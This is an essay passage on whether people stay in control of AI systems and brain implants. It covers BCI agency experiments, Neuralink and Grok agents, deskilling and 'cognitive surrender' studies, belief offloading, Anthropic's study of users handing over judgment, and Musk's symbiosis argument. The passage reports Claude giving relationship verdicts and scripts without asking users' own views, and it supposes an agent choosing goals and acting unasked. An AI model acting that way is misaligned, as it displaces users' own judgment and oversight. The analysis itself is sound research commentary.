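The sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action, doesn't seem reliable enough for people to notice when a machine takes over too much. In *Visual feedback dominates the sense of agency for brain-machine actions* (2015), Evans and colleagues had people control a BCI and secretly altered what they saw it do. When people controlled the BCI well and the altered feedback departed from their action, they felt less agency. But when they controlled it badly and the alteration corrected the result, their feeling of agency could be high, and could even rise as the alteration grew. People seem to have judged mainly by whether the right thing happened on the screen.

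The participants could not override the alterations, and had no reason to want to override the helpful ones. That combination is worrying for shared control because a good copilot, like these experimenters, turns poor commands into good results. The user may feel more in control the more the copilot intervenes.

Serino and colleagues studied a man with paralysed limbs and an implant in his motor cortex (*Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces*, 2022). The system read which hand movement he was attempting and stimulated his arm muscles to produce it. On some trials the experimenters gave him feedback that didn't match his attempt, which he couldn't prevent. He reported whether each movement felt like his own, and mismatches weakened that feeling. Activity in his motor cortex also carried information about the mismatch. A future decoder might be able to use that signal to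 quickly undo a movement that the brain registers as wrong. It would presumably miss the cases that Evans and colleagues found, where the machine interferes and the user is pleased with the result.

People's preference for more control over robotic arms suggests that they notice when a machine takes over a whole action, but they may be much worse at noticing when it slightly changes an action of their own.

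### Implants at the end of 2026

Few people have these devices so far. Neuralink had 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, according to Reuters, and the company counted more than 30 by late November. That month the US regulator, the FDA, gave it permission for a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

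Neuralink's users control computers, phones and in some cases robotic arms. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one recipient, Nick, has used a robotic arm to feed himself. Alex, the second person to receive the implant, was moving a cursor within five minutes of first connecting the device, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update*.

Its rival Synchron threads its electrodes through a vein in the neck, which avoids opening the skull, but the electrodes have to record through the wall of a blood vessel. Ten people received the first version, and one has used it for more than five years. On 12 November 2026 Synchron paused enrollment in a trial of the second version because of a problem with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), reports that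 the company had found no safety problem and that the FDA had not asked for the pause.

Another company, Paradromics, put its implant in its first long-term participant in June, a woman in her sixties whose motor neuron disease has badly affected her speech. By September she could choose her own words, answer open questions and talk to her grandchildren by phone. The first sentence she made up herself was "Okay, I have a lot to say," and it came out without an error. The company chose which sentences to publish, so this example doesn't show how often the system is wrong.

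Paradromics also found distinct patterns of brain activity for attempted speech and for imagined speech, in which a person says something internally without trying to move. Imagined speech would be less tiring, but people say many things to themselves that they would never say aloud. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, decoded imagined sentences with up to 74 per cent accuracy and detected traces of numbers while participants silently counted. As a safeguard, they tested a decoder that stays off until the user imagines an unusual password, so the user decides when inner speech is decoded.

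Neuralink's recent work on speech has moved some of that decision to the software. In a September demonstration, a participant with ALS named Kenneth Shock started the system, thought "I love you" and confirmed it before a synthetic voice said the words to his partner, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026). In October, engineers spent 72 hours at a participant's home building new features. The fullest account, by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), names him as Kenneth. Until then, he had to press a button before and after speaking. The engineers replaced the button with software that detects from his brain activity when he means to speak. Pressing the button was a burden for a man who can barely move, but it was also how he told the machine to listen, which the software now has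 to infer.

He used the new features to order a coffee and to phone his wife for the first time in seven years. He could also imagine saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok, the AI assistant from another of Musk's companies, would take over the computer and do it. In the demonstration, it opened YouTube. 凤凰网 points out that doing a task by cursor can take dozens or hundreds of small commands, with the user watching throughout, whereas the agent needs only one sentence. When he used Grok, he chose the goal and the machine carried out the steps he would otherwise have directed himself.

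That does not reduce his control when the task is to open a website, because he can see at once whether it worked. A request to sort out his insurance would be harder to check. Anyone who delegates to an agent faces the same difficulty, with or without an implant, although stepping in may take him longer.

### Whose words they were

A more awkward case is that of Bradford Smith, the first Neuralink recipient with ALS, who could not speak and typed by moving a cursor with his implant. In 2025, Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Smith was using Grok to help draft his replies on the social network X. Smith also had an app that listened to conversations and suggested things for him to say in a copy of his old voice. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, the app suggested a bouquet of carrots. Smith liked the joke and chose it.

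Smith didn't think of the joke, though his friend may well have assumed that he had. But he adopted the words and answered for them, as people do when they send greeting cards with printed verses and politicians do when they deliver speeches that others wrote. Nobody thinks the sender or the politician is a mere bystander.

Choosing one of four suggestions takes two bits of information. A twenty-word reply contains around 100 bits, on the usual estimate that English text carries about one bit per character, so Smith would have provided about a fiftieth of the information in such a reply. That fraction is some evidence of who composed the reply, but not much of who was in charge, because a good editor can change the meaning of a page with one small edit.

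How much of a reply comes from Smith depends on whether it would have been different if he had wanted to say something different. It would have been if the suggestions are varied and he can type his own reply instead. If all four are cheerful and he is not, he can pick a cheerful one, or reject them all and spend several minutes typing while the conversation moves on without him. Over a year of such choices, his friends might come to think he is somewhat jollier than he is. Smith hoped eventually to have a model trained on his own past writing, with his opinions and style. Its suggestions would fit him better on average, but they would be least reliable on anything he had changed his mind about. These problems don't mean he would have been better off without the app, since the alternative was often to say nothing.

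### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. Their estimate is a reason to doubt the common hope that a faster connection will solve problems like Smith's and let a person direct a machine as fluently as her own hand.

Zheng and Meister estimated how much information a person produces when typing. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits a second. They found rates of the same order in speech, video games and memory contests, while the senses take in something like a billion bits a second. They concluded that the bottleneck is in the brain rather than the fingers. They predicted that Musk, with an implant,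 would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggested that he might as well use a telephone.

BCI results so far are consistent with this. People with working hands reach 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse on Neuralink's cursor test. Several implant recipients have beaten that, and the company's record is 11.32. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct choice is worth nearly 10 bits, so that record would mean a little more than one correct choice a second. The best implant users are faster than mouse users, but not yet by much. The test counts deliberate choices of a target, so the same limit may apply.

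In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski disputed Zheng and Meister's estimate because it leaves out rapid muscular control, such as the many adjustments a person makes to catch herself when she trips. The objection seems correct, and it matters for prosthetic limbs, where fast unconscious corrections are part of the person's own action. It matters less for directing an AI, where the person's contribution is mostly a series of choices she could describe.

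Another objection is that bits don't measure importance. A "no" to a yes-or-no question carries one bit, but it can cancel a war. So a person might control a great deal with 10 bits a second, if she uses them on the right questions and understands what she is answering.

An implant could also exceed the limit by reading signals the person never chose to send. The headband in Bashkansky's vignette picks up vague confusion and annoyance and turns them into instructions. Such signals could give the machine much more information about its user and would probably improve its guesses, but she wouldn't have decided anything more herself.

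A faster outgoing link might do little for control, as in the case of the woman whose assistant makes 2,000 small decisions a day. If a fair description of each decision takes 50 words and she reads four words a second, she needs about seven hours to read them all. Sending back 2,000 yes-or-no answers at 10 bits a second takes a little over three minutes, so an implant that sent them instantly would save her only that much time.

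## Handing over memory, judgment and belief without an implant

The woman with thirty aids had handed over several different kinds of mental work to software before she got her first implant. Some kinds matter much more than others for whether she is in charge.

### Four things a person can hand over

Discussions of cognitive offloading usually start with the account that the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert gave in 2016, in which people offload when they use physical action to reduce the mental effort a task takes. This definition is broad enough to cover both tilting one's head to read a sideways page and saving passwords on a computer, two examples given in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026). It concerns how much effort a person saves, but for questions of control it also matters what sort of work she has stopped doing, which could be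 storage, calculation, judgment or the choice of goals.

Suppose a woman is wondering whether her father should move into a care home. A machine could store his medical records and calculate how long his savings would last at each home's fees. It could also judge which home is best or whether he is still safe living alone. And it could choose the goal, by treating his safety as more important than his wish to stay in his own house.

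Handing over storage and calculation mostly leaves her in charge, because the right output doesn't depend on what she cares about. Her father's savings will last the same number of months whether she values safety or independence, and she can check the sum on another calculator. Some philosophers would even count a reliable notebook as part of her mind. But which home is best depends on how she weighs cost, distance and the kindness of the staff, and a machine that picks one may use weights that aren't hers. If it also chooses the goal, her values no longer guide its work.

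The boundaries between memory, judgment and belief are blurry. A program that chooses which of her ten thousand stored notes to show her is judging what matters, and a forecast of her father's savings contains guesses about inflation that look like arithmetic.

People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think a lost skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what they value or to act on it. To stay in charge, people also need the skills to notice the machine's mistakes. GPS mistakes are fairly easy to notice, since a driver can usually see whether she has arrived.

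### When the assistant disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, testing how people work on their own after an AI has helped them. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States through an online research platform.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, and the control group had no help. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Liu and colleagues then removed it without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone. Pay didn't depend on correct answers and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers took skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

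While they had the AI, people solved more problems than the controls and skipped fewer. On the last three problems, which they did without it, they solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the controls solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. The differences were 0.45 standard deviations for solving and 0.27 for skipping, which psychologists would call small to moderate.

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this experiment. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying from the AI. About 26 per cent of the controls dropped out of the analysis, compared with only 3 per cent of the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions to begin with than the AI group.

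The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The controls also got a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen, so both groups lost a sidebar before the final problems. This time the AI group solved 71 per cent of them and the controls 77, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The AI group skipped 10 per cent and the controls 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The flaw may therefore explain much of the first result, though not all of it.

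In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. After five questions with or without the AI, they answered three alone. The AI group got 76 per cent of these right and skipped 8 per cent, while the controls got 89 per cent right and skipped 1 per cent. Both differences were 0.42 standard deviations.

How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the controls. Because people chose how to use the assistant, this doesn't establish that hints are harmless. Those who ignored the assistant solved 89 per cent, well above the controls, though neither group had used one. That suggests the keener or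 more able people tended to leave it alone. The groups' scores on the early test did not differ significantly, but its three easy problems were a weak measure of ability.

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The controls had also just done about a dozen problems by themselves, so part of the gap may come from the AI group missing practice rather than losing ability. That is fairly reassuring for adults in a fifteen-minute session, but less so for a child, who could miss so much practice that they never learn fractions.

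The skipping is more directly relevant to control than the fractions are. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder, but they didn't test this explanation. If they are right, the woman will become less willing to check her assistant as it gets faster, because spending ten minutes on something it does in two seconds will feel harder.

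### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known study of deskilling among professionals is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. As part of a trial, the centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

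The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be slight or very large.

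This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes that winter could have contributed. The later patients were a little younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the fall in the average number of all adenomas could be due to chance. The Decoder notes that the study covered only one AI system and very experienced doctors. There is also some contrary evidence from a study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal" about this kind of AI.

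If the fall is real, the doctors may have got used to searching less hard. That would be easier to reverse than forgetting what an adenoma looks like, which seems unlikely to happen in three months to doctors with decades of practice.

Patients could still gain overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. But those trials compared examinations with and without AI, so they overstate the AI's benefit if their doctors also searched less carefully without it. Doctors who search less carefully may also be worse at finding what the AI has missed, although Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure that.

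### Accepting a wrong answer

A person can also lose control without losing any skill, if she is able to spot a mistake but doesn't use that ability. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender". Someone who surrenders takes the machine's answer as her own with hardly any scrutiny, whereas someone who offloads gives a tool part of a problem and keeps reasoning about the rest.

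The experiments used seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each with a short explanation.

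People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. They followed it 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent right when its answer was wrong.

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the problem, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall. If that whole drop came from the 52.8 per cent of puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, the advice changed a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 consultations. In most of the other cases where people followed the advice, they would probably have been wrong without it.

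Confidence averaged 77 per cent among people with access to the chatbot and 65 per cent among those working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third study, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are also less willing to admit ignorance when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

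Shaw and Nave tried to change this behaviour. In their second study, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made everyone less accurate but didn't reliably change how well people told good advice from bad. In the third, with 450, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and found out at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others, but still followed it more than half the time.

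The payment and feedback also raised the share of puzzles people solved alone from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. Wrong advice still lowered their score by about 19 points, to 45.5 per cent, compared with a drop of about 12 points for people without payment or feedback. This comparison is rough because each person tried only one puzzle alone, but it gives no sign that wrong advice stopped affecting motivated people.

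A chatbot that is wrong half the time is much worse than the assistants people normally use, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a reliable system can be sensible. Someone whose assistant is right 99 times in 100 would do worse by disputing every answer, but she would still have trouble recognising the wrong one. In these experiments, people recognised some wrong answers but missed most of them.

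### Beliefs that come from an assistant

The participants could forget a puzzle's answer afterwards, but beliefs last longer and affect later decisions. Guingrich and colleagues use the term "belief offloading" for relying on an AI to form or maintain a belief, and they set three conditions for it.

Their first condition, uptake, is that the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI told her, including how it framed the matter. The second, formation, is that she starts reasoning from the belief or acting on it. The third, integration, is that the belief persists and keeps guiding her in other situations. After that, it may affect related beliefs.

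In one of their examples, a man asks an AI how to raise a problem with his partner. If it only helps with the wording, that is ordinary cognitive offloading. But suppose it adds that his partner's behaviour was inconsiderate, and he comes to believe that his partner doesn't respect him. He starts an argument because of this belief, and months later it still affects how he interprets his partner's behaviour. All three conditions now hold, although he asked only for help with the wording and may feel he reached the conclusion himself.

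A person can delegate research to an AI and still make the decision herself. If she asks for the arguments on both sides of a policy and then makes up her own mind, she keeps control of the belief. She gives up that control if she believes the policy is good mainly because the AI endorsed it.

Guingrich and colleagues say that all three conditions in their definition are necessary, but later allow that uptake and formation may be enough. The conditions are also very broad. If the woman learns from a chatbot that grapefruit interferes with her medicine, stops eating it and remembers this for years, she meets all three and is better off. People have long got beliefs this way from teachers and newspapers. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates and frames a claim instead of passing on a belief held elsewhere, but newspaper columnists also frame claims.

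Whether she stays in control seems to depend more on whether she would drop the belief given good evidence against it, and on whether it leads her to act against her own values. In another of their examples, someone does act against his values. A newcomer to Cambridge asks an AI where to buy food, and it suggests Waitrose, an expensive supermarket. He shops there for months, though he would have chosen the cheaper Aldi if he had thought about what he and his friends care about.

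Guingrich and colleagues collected no data to test this proposal. They leave open who is most prone to belief offloading and whether anything measurable predicts that a new belief will stick. Shaw and Nave's results are some evidence for uptake, because people gave answers they would not have given without the chatbot. But they didn't ask anyone a week later what they still believed, so their results can't show integration.

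### How often people let an assistant decide

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this outside the laboratory. They used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

The researchers rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, would let the AI make her moral judgments, or would let it make decisions that depend on her values. A conversation might be rated severe for moral judgment if the user said she trusted only the AI's ethical guidance. According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases of handing over moral judgment occurred in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and severe cases of handing over decisions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each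 kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and sent what it wrote with little or no change. Others asked whether they or their partner was in the wrong, and accepted the verdict. Anthropic stresses that the users wanted these scripts and verdicts. Claude supplied them instead of asking the users what they themselves thought.

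These mostly measure risk, since a user who sends a message that an AI wrote may agree with every word. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm through delegated actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. Typically, the user had sent a message and regretted it, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurred. They found no confirmed harm to moral judgment, but they could have detected it only if the user came to regret the judgment and said so in the same conversation.

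The rates are low, but a rate per conversation doesn't show how many people are affected. If the severe cases of handing over moral judgment were spread at random, someone who has five conversations a day, or 1,825 a year, would have about a 58 per cent chance of at least one each year. The cases are almost certainly not random, and a small number of people probably account for most of them. Those people may be handing over a large part of their lives.

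Among users who rated conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down, approval was also higher than average where the risk was moderate or severe. It fell below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. In more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed.

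### Agents that use a person's accounts

The users who regretted their messages had at least read them and pressed "send", a step that a personal agent can remove. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reports that a Dot can proactively browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects.

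Delegating an action usually means delegating some judgment too. Say a woman asks an agent to buy her sister a birthday present for under $50. The agent looks up the address, which is storage, and keeps to the budget, which is calculation, but it also has to judge what her sister would like. If it shows her three options, the final judgment is still hers. If it picks a present and buys it, she has handed over that judgment as well. If it notices the birthday and sends a present without being asked, it has also chosen the goal. She might have preferred to phone, or she might not be speaking to her sister.

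She may be happy with all of this. Busy people have long had secretaries send flowers in their name, and an agent with enough information about her could help her treat people more thoughtfully than she would alone. She can also see the present on her bank statement and tell the agent not to do it again. It is harder for her to correct things the agent didn't do, because she won't see an email it decided wasn't worth sending unless she thinks to ask.

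We can infer little about such agents from Sharma and colleagues' figures, because they come from conversations in which people mostly had to carry out the AI's suggestions themselves, which gave them a chance to change their minds. People using an agent would have to deliberately stop to think, and they may feel that doing so would put them behind competitors who don't.

### Plato's complaint about writing

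There is a good case that none of this is new. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. He was probably right that readers memorise less, but hardly anyone would give up writing to memorise more. Calculators weakened people's mental arithmetic, and most adults don't miss the skill. If Dean Ball is right that writing made longer chains of reasoning possible, people gained far more from writing than they lost.

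*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) takes up this objection and gives three reasons why AI is different. First, writing took over memory and calculators took over arithmetic, but AI can take over the judgment that those tools existed to serve. Second, companies often design AI products to keep people using them, which nobody did with calculators. Third, a personalised AI keeps learning about its user while she gets less practice.

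The point about judgment is the strongest, though people have always delegated judgment to doctors, lawyers and spouses. The other two points depend on the product. Margondai and colleagues concede that the point about learning doesn't apply to systems that remember nothing about their users. An assistant could also be designed to make people need it less.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI for mathematics retained less knowledge, and that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had not caused a similar decline. The paper's explanation, that the older tools left the reasoning to the student, fits the results but is an interpretation of them.

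Another reply is that offloading frees people to think about more important things. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, accept this but add that offloading makes people's thinking depend on the technology and on its developers' choices. If the woman no longer spends her evenings on bills, she can spend them thinking about her father. But people may not use the time that way. Shaw and Nave's participants had one puzzle in front of them and nothing else to do, and they still accepted most of the wrong answers. However, they had little at stake, and the woman would presumably try harder for her father.

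The objection that short studies can't show lasting loss applies strongly to Liu and colleagues' experiments and less strongly to the three months of colonoscopies. Longer studies exist, but they are harder to interpret. Margondai and colleagues cite a three-year follow-up in which people who relied more on GPS had poorer spatial memory, and they call the overall evidence "convergent rather than conclusive". They also accept that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. That would help a doctor who had a month to practise, but not one whose AI failed during an examination.

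So permanent deskilling remains a reasonable worry, but there is little direct evidence for it. The immediate drop in unaided performance is better established, but it is modest, and for fractions it hardly matters to an adult with a calculator. The finding that people accept wrong answers has the strongest support, because it doesn't depend on anyone losing a skill or on effects that build up over years. It appeared within a single session in all three of Shaw and Nave's studies, even though some participants could have solved the puzzles alone.

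Payment and feedback helped those people, but they could get feedback only because the puzzles had known answers. The woman could get the same kind of feedback on her father's savings, but nobody can tell her afterwards with the same authority whether she was right to put his safety ahead of his wish to stay at home.

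## The argument that a small human part can steer a large machine part

Elon Musk has argued that people could direct a machine that does nearly all their thinking, because a small, simple part of the human brain already directs a much larger and smarter part. People who accept most of a chatbot's wrong answers seem badly placed to do this.

### Musk's three layers

The fullest account of the argument is Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, which Tim Urban wrote in 2017 after interviewing Musk. It divides the brain into two layers. The limbic system, a set of structures deep in the brain, supplies drives such as hunger, fear and anger, while the cortex does the reasoning. According to Muskwiki, an online collection of his remarks, Musk said in 2019 that the smart cortex serves the dumb limbic system. He wants to add a third layer, a customised AI in the cloud that connects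 directly to the brain. It would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system.

Urban points out that a hungry person says "I'm hungry", not that her limbic system is hungry. Musk expects people to identify with the AI in the same way. A user will feel that she solved the problems it solves, and that she is arguing with herself when it disagrees with her. He thinks this depends on bandwidth, because AI will remain separate from people as long as they communicate with it by moving two thumbs over a phone. The more separate it is, he thinks, the more likely it is to turn on them.

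Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. In the brain, a small and simple part sets the goals of a much larger and cleverer part.
2. With a fast enough connection, an AI would become part of the person, as her cortex is.
3. An AI that is part of a person serves that person's goals.
4. So the human part would stay in charge of the machine part, however large the machine part became.

Musk is less definite than this. When Urban objected that a person would still think far more slowly than a computer, Musk answered that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". Urban was also unsure. One night it seemed obvious to him that the AI would be him, but when he tried to explain this to a friend the next day, he confused them both.

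Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*, reports that Musk still gave symbiosis with AI, through faster communication, as Neuralink's long-term goal. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said people already have a digital third layer in their phones, computers and watches. The phone is an awkward example for him because it is also Altman's example of a machine that controls its user. A social media feed serves the company that runs it at least as much as the person scrolling. If a phone is a third layer, premise 3 is already false for part of that layer. Musk could say the connection is still too slow, but a faster connection would mostly deliver more of the same feed.

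He also makes a political argument that billions of people with their own AIs would keep one another in check, so no one person could take over. That might well limit what any one person could do, but it assumes that each AI follows its own user, which the argument about layers was supposed to establish.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, defended a claim similar to premise 2, that the machine would become part of the person, but about much simpler tools. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with mild Alzheimer's disease who writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. A woman called Inga also hears about it, but she remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers think that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called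 it to mind, and that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, which they regard as part of his memory.

Their general principle is that anything that would count as thinking inside the head should also count as thinking outside it. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that a person's beliefs can be outside her brain from the claim that a device can do part of her thinking. An example of the second is a calculator that the person keeps clipped to her and consistently uses. An AI connected to the brain would presumably both store information and process it.

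Clark and Chalmers think only some of the things a person uses are part of that person's mind. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes four conditions that the notebook meets. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically accepts what he reads. He also accepted each entry at some point in the past, which is why it is there. Clark, in *Memento’s Revenge*, gives only the first three. By those three, he thinks, an implant that rotated images on request would be part of someone's mind, but a book at home would not, and neither would Google on a phone, because people don't automatically trust what it gives them.

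Clark wrote that before chatbots. Shaw and Nave's participants followed a chatbot about four times in five even when it was wrong, which is fairly close to automatic acceptance. An always-on AI that the woman reached through an implant could therefore meet Clark's first three conditions. It would mostly fail the fourth, because a generative AI produces new material that she can't have already accepted.

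In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applied his view to such systems and argued that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think these systems need their own category, between creation that a person steers from within and processes that extend beyond her. Bradford Smith's bouquet of carrots joke seems to fit this category, because he had not intended to make it until his app suggested it.

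Two objections to Clark and Chalmers have little to do with control. The first, which is the most common, is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address itself when he looks. Clark replies that one could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. The second, from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, is that marks on paper, unlike brain states, get their meaning from convention. Clark answers that someone who solves a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles is certainly thinking, even though the meaning of the circles is a convention.

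Kim Sterelny objects that the parts of a body evolved together, under pressure to send one another reliable signals, whereas other people can sabotage anything outside the body. Somebody could alter Otto's notebook, for example. Clark accepts that people are vulnerable to such tricks, but replies that they don't carefully check everything they see either, which is why stage magic works. His reply may be enough to count the notebook as part of Otto's mind, but it doesn't make the notebook any safer. An AI on a company's servers is also exposed, even if the woman reaches it through an implant, because the company could change it overnight. Urban worries that a hacker could alter someone's vote through a brain interface without the person finding out.

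### Part of a mind without being under its control

Keith Butler argued that Otto's notebook can't be part of Otto's mind because the brain always has the final say. Clark replied by applying the same test inside the head. If only the frontal lobes had the final say, Otto's mind would consist only of his frontal lobes, and if no part of the brain had it, he would have no mind at all. Otto's stored memories don't make his decisions, yet it would be absurd to say that they aren't part of him.

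This seems right, but it leaves premise 3 unsupported. If being part of a mind doesn't depend on who controls what, then Musk could prove that the AI was part of the woman's mind without showing that it served her goals.

Ordinary minds already contain things that don't serve their owner's goals. A smoker's craving is part of his mind, even if he has spent ten years trying to get rid of it. Urban attributes his urge to procrastinate to his limbic system and his intention to work to his cortex. Both are part of him, but that doesn't determine whether he works. An accountant, by contrast, can follow her client's wishes exactly without being part of the client.

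The condition of automatic acceptance makes the problem worse, because the less the woman questions what the machine gives her, the stronger the case for counting it as part of her mind, and the less likely she is to notice when it goes wrong. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* suggests a possible solution. It describes a man called Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees faces, although they are always correct. His memory is presumably still part of his mind. If so, something can be part of a mind without being trusted automatically, and the woman could regard an implanted AI as part of herself while continuing to check it. She would lose some of the ease Musk hopes for, though, since she would have to stop and ask which of her thoughts had come from the machine.

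### How a tenth of the brain steers the rest

Premise 1, that a small part of the brain sets the goals of a large one, needs better support than Musk's neuroscience. His layers resemble the "triune brain", a theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which evolution stacked three brains. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Two subsystems*, calls that theory rubbish, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers half a billion years ago. But Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks a story with two parts is correct, and he mentions Musk among several people who tell a similar one.

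In his version, more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume learns from scratch. This learning subsystem includes the cortex and structures such as the hippocampus and amygdala that the old theory put in the limbic system. Early in life its output is more or less random. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Its circuits come largely from the genes and contain specific instructions, such as to get goosebumps in the cold.

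Hunger shows how the small part steers the large one. When a child is short of food, circuits in the steering subsystem make her feel hungry and start rewarding the cortex for getting food. Whatever she did just before a reward becomes more likely next time. Over the years she learns to open the fridge, then to shop, and eventually to hold a job, even though the steering subsystem has no concept of a fridge or a salary. Byrnes thinks this kind of training largely explains why people learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts, though he admits the example is oversimplified.

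Byrnes also argues from people he calls high-functioning sociopaths, who can explain what fairness is and make elaborate plans but aren't moved by fairness. If their learning is normal and their innate social drives are not, a small difference in steering makes a very large difference to what a person cares about. He bases this partly on a couple of people he has known, so the evidence is only suggestive. His general account has some support from others in the field. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls it a remarkable synthesis of the literature.

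If Byrnes is right, premise 1 is true, and one part of the brain can direct another at least nine times its size without understanding what the larger part is doing. This is encouraging for the woman, who won't understand most of what her machines do.

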